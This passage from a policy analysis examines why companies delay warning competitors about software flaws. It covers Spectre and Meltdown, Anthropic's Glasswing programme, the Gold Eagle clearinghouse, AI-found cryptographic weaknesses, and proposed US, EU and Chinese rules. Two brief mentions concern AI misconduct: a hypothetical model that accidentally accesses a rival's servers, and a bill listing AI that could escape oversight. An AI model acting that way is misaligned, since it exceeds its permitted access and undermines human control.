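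The embargo ended six days early. On 2 January 2018 the technology news site The Register worked out the outline of the problem, partly from changes Linux developers had made in public. The companies published the next day, 216 days after Google's first report. Some fixes were still poor, and on 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its updates because it was making computers restart unexpectedly.

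TechCrunch reported that several smaller cloud companies, including Scaleway, Packet and OVH, then set up a shared chat channel and swapped what they had learned about the patches. They compete for the same customers, but they began cooperating within days. The flaws were already public, so nobody in the channel risked breaking an embargo or losing a head start. The episode shows that rivals will help each other when sharing carries little risk. A's decision on day 6 is harder because the flaw is still secret.

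### Project Glasswing, from April 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, after its Mythos model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It named eleven partners and gave them and more than 40 other organisations access to the model. Many of the partners compete, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud services and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks in security software. Anthropic let participants scan their own products and open-source code, so several have probably searched the same libraries.

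A partner in Anthropic's programme that finds a flaw in its own product does not have to tell anyone until it has a fix. For open-source code, Anthropic reports its own findings to the maintainers. Sharing between partners was looser, as Anthropic announced at the launch that they would share information with each other "to the extent they're able". The partners did not promise to warn companies outside the programme, although those companies might run the same code.

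The access agreements contained confidentiality terms, but accounts of those terms differ. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, there was never a specific non-disclosure agreement for Glasswing. Partners had asked for protection before they would share sensitive findings, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who objected to the terms, wrote in a letter that Anthropic had required an agreement that prevented any sharing of critical flaws with other organisations (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). The two accounts disagree mainly about who wanted the restriction, which a partner's lawyers would have had to respect in either case.

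In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. According to Babu, they could share with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, subject to the usual norms of responsible disclosure. The restriction on sharing had therefore lasted about five weeks.

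Gottheimer's office credited his letter with the change, but the evidence for that is thin. The office released the letter on 18 May, the day the change became public, but American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic had told partners in the preceding days. The published letter is undated, so Anthropic may have received it privately before it told them. Financial regulators had also been pressing in private for wider access to the findings, The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports. The letter may have sped up a change that Anthropic was already making.

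The new terms allow partners to warn others but do not require it. American Banker gives the example of JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, which can now tell smaller banks about flaws in software they all use. It is unknown how often partners do this. The Next Web also reports critics' complaint that 40 to 50 organisations still see the findings before anyone else. Singh's antitrust critique of the programme also began with this exclusivity. Partners can no longer cite the confidentiality terms as a reason for not disclosing a flaw in a shared library, but they may still stay quiet to keep their head start.

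Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. The speed can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's counts for open-source code at two dates, the first of which was quoted on a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
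| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

In those 164 days Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three a day. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true figure is probably lower, partly because Anthropic may miss unannounced patches. Still, five weeks of contractual secrecy looks short compared with this backlog.

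Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects do. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day. It attributed the difference in speed largely to ownership, since these customers could change the code themselves, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers. In the running example, B can likewise assign engineers to its own product, but the library depends on whoever has time to fix it.

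Partners in the programme verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but this figure, the programme's largest, is also the hardest to check. Anthropic took it from a survey of some partners and expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the total, because flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in Anthropic's records. The 129,000 could therefore include many flaws that competitors also have, or hardly any.

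Critics doubt the open-source figures as well. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers had exploited. It also found that the curl project had rejected 19 of 34 reports from a new Anthropic scanning service, accepted six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. The curl results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's claim that outside reviewers confirm 94% of findings, because reviewers count a bug as real even if the maintainers already know about it or consider it outside what they need to defend against. The scanning service also leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

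According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's ledger listed two findings as duplicates on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November. Anthropic probably labelled a backlog all at once, since it updates the ledger in large batches and a sudden wave of rediscoveries is unlikely. Some of the duplicates may also be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice. Even so, the number suggests that somebody else already knew about many of the flaws while Anthropic was waiting to report them.

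Glasswing had no clear end. In June Anthropic extended it to more organisations in the US and abroad, and planned to add infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. On 6 October it began moving the members into the top tier of a wider programme for vetted security teams. That reduces the exclusivity that critics objected to, but companies in the lower tiers work with more safeguards, so they may still miss flaws that a top-tier competitor can find.

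### Gold Eagle, from July 2026

Gold Eagle is a government clearinghouse meant to handle AI-discovered flaws from many finders at once, including companies, researchers and government agencies. It is also supposed to look for flaws itself.

It grew out of concern in Congress as well as the White House. On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties, including Gottheimer, wrote to the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. In the letter, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), they asked for a plan to receive, check and prioritise large numbers of AI-generated reports. They also asked which legal, confidentiality, antitrust or liability barriers were slowing coordination, and whether Congress should update CISA 2015.

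Less than three weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which addressed the first request but not the second. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber agency and others to form a voluntary clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning so that companies don't all search the same code, discover and validate flaws, and help decide which patches come first.

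The White House announced Gold Eagle in mid-July and said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports and prioritising patches (CyberScoop, *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, 2026). A senior official told The Record that the aim was to stop companies wasting resources by scanning for or fixing the same flaws. In August, CISA and the Treasury released the software that screens and organises the reports (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

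A report goes through several steps:

1. The finder submits it through the cyber agency's existing programme for coordinated disclosure.
2. Gold Eagle does the first screening. It checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it.
3. The cyber agency discloses the flaw to those who can fix it through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs.

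GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle inside VINCE, so the tool is a faster front end to an older system. That may be its best feature. The institute also houses the coordination centre CERT/CC. In the study by Arora and colleagues, vendors patched flaws faster when CERT/CC handled them. VINCE lets a coordinator open a case and invite every vendor known to be affected. A could therefore report the library flaw once and leave the coordinator to bring in B and C, without having to email a competitor.

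The order gives A no legal protection for doing this. It neither bars lawsuits nor grants an antitrust exemption, and a president couldn't do either by order, because only Congress can take away a private company's right to sue. A would have to rely on CISA 2015 and use its approved channels. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, a note by the law firm K&L Gates dated 29 July 2026, found no official guidance on how companies should take part or on what confidentiality rules would cover their reports.

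A's lawyers might be more nervous about another part of the order, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer without authorisation. This is aimed at criminals, and the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research still applies. But if A's model accidentally accessed B's servers, A's report would be an admission, and prosecutors now have instructions to look for such access.

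The cause of the delays in sharing through Gold Eagle is unclear, because the government doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many were real or how long it took to pass them on. The missing guidance is a plausible cause, at least for the first weeks, and so is a lack of capacity. Screening out duplicates saves maintainers time, but someone must still write and test the patch. The order also asks officials to look for grants to fund AI tools that detect flaws, though flaws are already being found much faster than they are fixed.

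*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought from the start that the government's promises were overblown, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. The clearinghouse continues, but new reports to it will lose the protection of CISA 2015 if Congress lets the act expire.

### The cryptographic weaknesses, 2026

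In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. These flaws come from the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. They don't affect the newer standards that the US government has adopted to resist quantum computers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

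Both companies told the US government promptly. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), talks between the government and the leading AI companies began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Google also took part, to a lesser extent. On 2 December the NSA publicly advised organisations to move to the newer standards at once, sooner than the companies had expected. That was when everyone else, including the AI companies' competitors, learned that they should hurry. Part of the reason became public three days later.

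Ordinary disclosure rules fit this case badly. Nobody makes or maintains mathematics, so the companies had no vendor to warn and no patch to wait for. Anthropic's policy on disclosure deadlines covers flaws in open-source software and in closed-source software that the company has permission to test. CISA 2015 defines a vulnerability broadly enough that it probably covers the findings, but it lets the companies decide whether to publish. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

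It's unclear how much the two competitors told each other. Their statement shows that they had agreed on what to announce by December, but not when either learned of the other's results or whether they exchanged technical details. Both could have stayed silent without contacting each other if each had followed the government's advice.

VandeHei reports that the government asked the companies to pause this line of research, and that it's unclear whether all of them did. If each company answered the request on its own, there was no agreement between competitors. If they promised each other to stop, a plaintiff could call that an agreement to limit research under antitrust law, and encouragement from officials wouldn't automatically protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that the government had known of and approved their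 scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on security even though chatbot subscribers were already suing both companies over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

The secrecy seems to have come more from national security concerns than from commercial or legal caution. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Telling the NSA also has a drawback that telling a software vendor doesn't, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws or keep them for its own use, and in May the 35 House members had asked whether AI-discovered flaws would require changes to it. In this case, the NSA's public warning suggests that officials gave defence at least some priority.

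Withholding the details did less harm here than it would for the library flaw. A company can adopt the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, because the replacement already exists. B and C can't patch the library if they know only that it has a flaw. The warning also worked imperfectly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their messages.

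According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), the companies' statement strongly suggests that no collapse of encryption is imminent. The repair will still take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years but now aim for the first half of 2027. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably need longer, even if they are told about the weaknesses.

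### What caused the delays

| Case | Law | Contract | Commercial interest | Capacity to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | No company publicly blamed it | Non-disclosure agreements kept Linux distributors apart | Largest customers heard first | Months of redesign |
| Project Glasswing | No company publicly blamed it | Confidentiality terms for about five weeks | Partners feared being targeted and may value a head start | About three open-source patches a day against 21 reports |
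| Gold Eagle | Protection depends on the channel and an expiring statute | No early guidance on confidentiality | Unknown | Screening speeds up, patch writing may not |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Government pressure for secrecy | None known | Unknown | Organisations must replace widely used systems |

Contracts caused the delays that are easiest to trace. Intel's agreements made engineers repeat each other's work, and Glasswing's terms kept findings inside a small group. Contracts were also the easiest barrier to change. Anthropic didn't need a new law to let its partners talk, and Linux developers later wrote a procedure for hardware flaws that doesn't rely on non-disclosure agreements. However, partners wanted secrecy before they would share at all.

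Limited capacity to fix flaws probably caused the longest delays, particularly in open-source software. Better sharing might help a little. B and C could send the library's maintainers a tested patch if A warned them early, and Intel's partners could have divided the work. But warning more competitors does not necessarily add more people who understand the faulty code.

Commercial interest is the hardest cause to identify. Large companies gained from knowing about Spectre early, and Glasswing's partners may still gain from their early knowledge, but neither fact proves that anyone withheld a warning for commercial gain.

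No company in these cases has publicly said that antitrust or liability law stopped it from warning a competitor. CISA 2015 was in force during all four, and its antitrust exemption and bar on lawsuits may be why nobody complained. The cases therefore can't show what would happen if the act expired for good.

These four cases are also a poor sample for measuring how often legal fears stop companies from reporting flaws to rivals. All four became public, so a company that successfully kept quiet could not be among them. Most of the companies involved are large and have lawyers who handle such questions every week, and Anthropic is a main party in two of the cases, so its practices count twice. Even a random sample of four would be too small. If legal fears silenced one in five companies that found a flaw in a rival's software, four cases picked at random would still include no silenced company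 about 41% of the time.

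## Proposed legal reforms and the record of similar laws

Five reforms could change the rules A faces when it wants to warn B and C, and each has either serious backers in the United States or a record elsewhere. Congress could renew CISA 2015, add a new antitrust protection or make reporting compulsory. Regulators could issue guidance, and AI companies could rewrite their contracts.

### Renewing CISA 2015

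If the act were renewed for ten years, A's lawyers could approve warnings to competitors once and stop checking whether it was still in force. Little else in the example would change, because an extension without amendments would keep section 1507(g), so B's licence and the terms of a pool such as Athena would still bind A.

Extending the law has broad support. Besides the 35 business groups that wrote to Congress in November, senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have pressed for a straightforward extension, according to Starks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine welcomed the February renewal in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), but warned that repeated short extensions and lapses make it hard for companies to plan.

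| Proposal | End date | Other changes | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Gary Peters's first bill | September 2035 | None | Blocked in the Senate |
| Peters's second bill | September 2035 | New name; cover backdated to 1 October 2025 | Blocked in the Senate |
| Representative Andrew Garbarino's bill | September 2035 | New name; wider definitions; outreach | Unanimous committee approval, no floor vote |
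| House defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Ten-year extension | – | No extension in the Senate's version |

Garbarino's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) is the only one of the first three bills that changes what companies may share. It would state expressly that a vulnerability can be in an AI system or in a company's software supply chain, and that the act covers industrial control systems. A's library flaw already qualifies, so A would mainly gain clearer text for its lawyers to rely on. The amendment does not change the definition of a security control, so a trick that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions would probably stay outside the act. It also does not change the antitrust exemption or section 1507(g).

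The outreach provision may do more, because Homeland Security's inspector general blamed poor outreach for the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing. It would give the department 90 days to start a plan for telling companies, particularly small and rural infrastructure operators, how to share and what protection they get.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like them to mention distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. He favours a medium-length renewal of the current text to give Congress time to rewrite it properly. According to the Congressional Research Service, a short extension lets Congress watch how the act works alongside newer laws, while a long one gives companies certainty.

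Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee, is the main obstacle to a long renewal. He wants any such renewal to include an amendment that would outlaw government pressure on social media companies over what their users post. He told Roll Call that the amendment has been ready "for over two years", but his talks with Peters have made no progress. A statute could settle when such pressure becomes unlawful, a question the Supreme Court left open in 2024 when it rejected a lawsuit over the pressure because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

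Paul's complaint is about the cyber agency, which shares its initials with the act, and Peters accuses him of confusing the two. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that the agency keeps its core powers when the act expires, so blocking renewal does little to restrain the agency directly. Blocking it does give Paul leverage, because so many other people want the act. As he describes it, his amendment would not affect a warning from A to B.

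The defence bill is currently the way to bypass Paul, though he has objected to earlier attempts to put a long extension in it. House and Senate negotiators have to reconcile their versions, and Congress often passes the bill at the end of the year or early in the next one, which could be after the act expires on 11 December 2026. The fallback is another stopgap like the one DiMolfetta (2026) described in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Congress could also leave the matter to its next session, when different people might be negotiating because Peters is retiring and Paul may move to another committee.

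If the act lapses first, Congress would need a new backdating clause, like the one in Peters's second bill, to cover the gap. Chemical Facility Security News, in *S 2983 Introduced* (2025), considered that clause unnecessary by December 2025 because Congress had already revived the act.

In 2008 Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity from lawsuits over their help with government surveillance, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2011. But backdating helps only a company that took the risk of sharing before the clause became law. It does not help customers of B and C if A stayed silent.

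### A new antitrust protection for AI risks

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would give companies an antitrust defence when they cooperate on certain dangers from AI. Latta had offered an earlier version in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), which provides only narrow protection for cooperation on ordinary software flaws.

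| Covered risk: that AI could | Does A's library flaw qualify? |
|---|---|
| Substantially help someone build or use a chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Perhaps, if the warning concerns a model that turns the flaw into an attack |
| Seriously disrupt critical infrastructure | Perhaps, if infrastructure uses the library and AI makes an attack likely |
| Escape oversight or control | No |
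| Improve itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above | No |
| Be stolen or weaponised by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran | Only if the flaw exposes an AI model to one of them |
| Be open to unauthorised access, copying or tampering | Only if the library is part of an AI system and the consequences are serious enough |

The bill covers dangers that AI systems pose or face. A flaw in an office-software library is an ordinary software risk, even if an AI model found it. A could argue that the first row applies because models now write exploits quickly, but that reading is strained, and CISA 2015 covers the flaw directly.

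The new defence is also harder to use. Under the June text, A would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for a listed purpose, apart from any insubstantial other use. B would be protected only if it had internal controls to prevent other uses of the information, such as sales. The defence covers only antitrust claims, whereas CISA 2015 also bars other lawsuits. The new act would therefore be a poor replacement if CISA 2015 expired.

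According to a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, current law already permits sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats. The bill would fill part of that gap. It would probably cover two developers who warn each other about a trick that gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot, and it might cover a firm's prompts and tooling for finding flaws, because "assistance" includes software and data.

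The bill's most ambitious provision would let companies agree to delay or limit the release of an AI model if they first gave written notice. The June text requires notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC, while Just Security describes the July bill as requiring notice to the Justice Department. Two developers could agree, for example, to hold back a powerful flaw-finding model while maintainers caught up on vulnerability reports. A and B could use the provision to delay their office software only if the delay concerned AI within it.

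The bill's supporters include Google, the Software and Information Industry Association and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share threat information. The fullest case for it is a Just Security article whose writers developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the sponsors' offices. They report that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in private, and that members of the Frontier Model Forum have never discussed how to counter distillation. This is good evidence of caution about discussing distillation, but much weaker evidence of caution about sharing ordinary software flaws. The writers also acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

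The critics mostly object to agreements on the pace of AI development. Law360 reported that one of them, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, doubts AI companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' push for an exemption "a ruse". Almost none of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November wanted Congress to write an exemption. One feared that a statute would lock in rules that technology would soon make obsolete, and another preferred regulating AI directly. The critics' arguments have little force against a narrow protection for sharing technical warnings, but the bill puts that protection in the same section as the one for joint delays.

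Congress passed a similar law, the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, in October 1998, when companies were checking whether their computers could handle the change of date to 2000. Until July 2001, it let competitors exchange information about the problem without antitrust liability, as long as they didn't fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts. The law's effect is hard to isolate because every company faced the same deadline and most had strong reasons of their own to cooperate.

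The 1998 act also had a rule, absent from CISA 2015, that in most civil cases barred a plaintiff from using a company's formal readiness disclosure against it to prove that the disclosure was true. A similar rule for flaw reports would help A, whose report may also be an admission about how it tested B's product. It would help B less, because B's legal problem is that it received the report and now knows about the flaw.

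The Defense Production Act of 1950 is closer to the new bill. It gives companies an antitrust defence, which they have to prove, for carrying out a voluntary agreement approved by the government. The Federal Emergency Management Agency completed such an agreement for medical supplies in August 2020, about five months after the COVID-19 national emergency began. The new bill requires notice instead of approval, so companies could act much faster, with less supervision.

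### Official guidance and faster review letters

Without action from Congress, the agencies could update their 2014 statement on security information with examples about AI-discovered flaws, or answer requests for review letters within days. Either step would give A's lawyers a recent document to cite when they approve the message on day 6, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue.

Guidance has wider support than an exemption. Just Security lists several groups that asked the agencies for guidance on AI risks, including the research organisation RAND and scholars at the free-market Mercatus Center and American Enterprise Institute. Several experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's July panel wanted the old safe harbours back because clear limits make it easier for lawyers to advise clients. Another panellist thought standards would be enough, without fixed thresholds for the number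 of competitors or the age of data. The American Antitrust Institute's opposition to safe harbours also applies to restoring the old ones.

The 2014 statement is the best test of whether guidance works, but its results are hard to interpret. Congress passed CISA 2015 only 20 months later, which Just Security takes as a sign that the statement had left too much uncertainty. The timing is weak evidence for that, because the House had already passed similar bills in 2012 and 2013. Companies therefore wanted a law before the agencies issued the statement. They also wanted protection from privacy and wiretapping claims, which antitrust guidance can't provide.

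In October 2014, less than six months after the statement, the Justice Department told the security firm CyberPoint that it didn't intend to challenge TruSTAR, a planned platform on which members would share reports of attacks and ways to fix the damage. Members were not to exchange prices or other commercially sensitive information. TruSTAR went into business, and the software company Splunk bought it in 2021. Just Security also concedes that CISA 2015 may not have changed the boundaries of antitrust law much, and credits it mainly with making them clearer. Good guidance could provide some of the same clarity, at least for federal enforcement.

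The antitrust agencies can respond quickly, as they did during the pandemic. On 24 March 2020 they promised to answer COVID-19 requests within seven days of receiving all the necessary information. The Justice Department issued its first letter on 4 April, to McKesson and four other medical distributors that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. It later cleared projects involving medicines, pork producers, antibody treatments and blood plasma. The companies could describe their plans openly, and federal officials were working alongside many of them.

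With the same seven-day target, A could make a request on day 5 and get an answer by day 12, leaving 18 days of the embargo to warn B and C. But A would need several days to prepare a complete file, and the answer would still come too late for many flaws. A letter would still suit a pool better, since its members could rely on it for thousands of later warnings. The agencies might also decline to treat flaws as an emergency. One of the Chamber's experts wanted "prompt (!)" replies, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

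Agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did with the collaboration guidelines in 2024. One of the Chamber's experts considers this an advantage over a statute because bad guidance is easier to remove, but it is a drawback for a company deciding whether to join a pool for several years.

### Rewriting the contracts

AI developers can change their contracts without an act of Congress. A developer could let customers share the flaws they find by default, as Anthropic now does for its Glasswing partners, and forbid sharing only for a stated reason, such as an active embargo. A customer could then warn other firms without asking the developer. Gottheimer's position that no contract should stop anyone from warning others goes further, because it would also override embargoes that protect users until a patch is ready. Companies worried about attackers would probably resist it.

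Congress could also make some gag clauses unenforceable. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that forbid customers to publish reviews of a product, and the FTC brought its first cases solely under that law in 2019. But the law protects only individuals, so it would not cover a company such as A, and it leaves trade secrets protected. A similar law for security warnings could let A warn B and anyone else who ships the affected component, while still allowing contracts to forbid publication before a patch is available.

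Standard embargo terms already work among competitors. The linux-distros mailing list lets makers of Linux systems, including Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical, receive flaw reports before the public does. Microsoft joined in 2019. Members accept the same written rules, share details only with colleagues who need them, and limit embargoes to 14 days. They have cooperated this way for many years without negotiating a contract for each flaw.

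In the running example the maintainers expect to publish on day 30, so A could not bring the library flaw to such a list before day 16. B and C would get two weeks to prepare instead of 24 days. The limit is short because a secret held by many companies is hard to keep, and a fixed end stops any member from extending the embargo to suit its own release schedule.

Standard terms can conflict with each other. In 2023 the Linux kernel's developers began telling people not to contact the linux-distros mailing list until they had agreed on a fix with the kernel's security team, because the list's publication rules didn't suit the way that team works. Many security teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels showing how widely a recipient may share a message. The labels save engineers from asking a lawyer what "confidential" means, but they don't set a date when secrecy ends and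 aren't a contract by themselves.

Wider protection for good-faith research would cover A's testing of B's product, which neither CISA 2015 nor an embargo clause does. The EU has gone further than the United States in limiting what licences can forbid. Under an EU directive on software, anyone with a lawful copy of a program may observe and test how it runs, and a contract can't take that right away. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's highest court held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, and that a licence may regulate how the purchaser does this but can't forbid it completely. A could therefore feed unusual inputs to its own copy of B's product in the EU whatever the licence said, but it couldn't rely on the ruling to send decompiled code to C.

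Belgium has protected researchers from prosecution since February 2023, even when they test an organisation's systems without permission. They must act without intent to harm, do no more than is necessary and report promptly to the organisation and to the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's consent to publish. Portugal added a similar exemption in December 2025 for researchers who seek no financial gain beyond normal professional pay. If B's servers were in Belgium, A could report how its model got in without admitting to a crime, but it would need the centre's consent to publish on day 90.

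Conditions about motive are as awkward for competitors as the word "solely" in the US Justice Department's policy. Legislators could base protection on conduct instead, for instance by protecting a company that reports the flaw to the vendor within a few days and doesn't share it with its own sales staff. The vendor could check whether the company had met that condition, but it can't check the company's motives.

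### Mandatory reporting in Europe and China

None of these reforms would require A to disclose anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could instead require some companies, such as security firms, cloud providers or operators of critical infrastructure, to share threat information. A 2022 law already requires many infrastructure companies to report incidents and ransom payments. The European Union and China have extended reporting duties to vulnerabilities, in very different ways.

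| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Those that attackers are exploiting | Any flaw in the company's product |
| First report | Within 24 hours | Within two days |
| Who receives it | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Warning foreign competitors | Allowed | Largely forbidden before publication |
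| In force since | 11 September 2026 | 1 September 2021 |

A manufacturer that sells in the EU must follow its first warning with a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If B finds an intruder in its logs on day 20, it has until day 21 to send the first warning.

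The Cyber Resilience Act will impose a more useful duty for shared code from December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share the code for any fix it has written. A would therefore have to send its report and patch to the library's maintainers, but it still wouldn't have to warn B and C.

More than 50 security experts, including people from Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the 24-hour rule in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that attackers would target a government collection of unpatched flaws and that intelligence agencies would use it. They wanted companies to report only after a fix existed. Legislators kept the 24 hours but let national teams delay passing on especially sensitive reports. Under the law, notifying doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, a protection similar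 to the American legal shield but narrower.

In the PHP case, any manufacturer that sold a product containing PHP in Europe and recognised an attack like the one Amazon recorded before the patches would have had one day to report it under the duty. The authorities might then have pressed for the patches to be released earlier. Reporting has been under way for less than three months, which is too short to tell whether the duty has this effect, and ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until 2028.

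China's rules require a product's maker to report its flaws to the ministry, and encourage outside finders to do the same. Finders may not publish a flaw before it is fixed without official approval, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. If A were Chinese and B and C American, A could tell B about the flaw in B's product. A could warn B and C about the library only by arguing that each counts as a provider because it ships the component, and few lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

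The best-known case followed within months. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of products. The flaw became public on 9 December. Two weeks later Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months because the company hadn't reported the flaw to the government promptly. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't at first recognised how serious the flaw was.

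Alibaba Cloud didn't make Log4j, and it had followed coordinated disclosure practice as the finder of the flaw. The ministry's response probably led other Chinese companies to report flaws to the state early, regardless of what the rules required. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the episode in 2022, found no evidence that China had used its advance knowledge of the Log4j flaw to break into networks, but worried that the rules would give the government early access to other flaws.

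Researchers disagree more about how much the rules changed than about their purpose. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* attributed a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of unknown flaws to the first full year of the rules. This attribution rests on timing, and better tools or more effort could also explain the rise. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced how the ministry shares reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. It showed how spies could obtain the flaws, but not how often they used them.

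It is harder to say whether Chinese researchers stopped reporting to foreign vendors. *Dragon Tails*, a 2022 Atlantic Council study, used the credits that large vendors give to finders to show how much those vendors had relied on researchers in China, but it could cover at most the first year of the rules. A fall in credits could also have other causes, because vendors credit some finders anonymously and the US had already sanctioned Qihoo 360, one of the most productive Chinese companies.

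The clearest effect was on what foreign companies told Chinese ones. Microsoft gives selected security firms details of flaws in its software shortly before it releases patches, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. After hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint in July 2025, Microsoft investigated whether a leak from this programme had helped them. It then stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. If A knew that B had to pass every warning to a government within two days, A would have the same reason to delay warning B.

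The European duty is less likely to have that effect, because it applies only once attackers are using the flaw, when secrecy has already partly failed. Congress would also have to decide when an American reporting duty begins. Anthropic's partners alone verified roughly a thousand flaws a day between April and July 2026. If Congress made companies report every verified flaw, Gold Eagle would have to screen them all. If it copied the European trigger, the government would receive far fewer reports, but A could still keep the library flaw from B and C until attackers used it.
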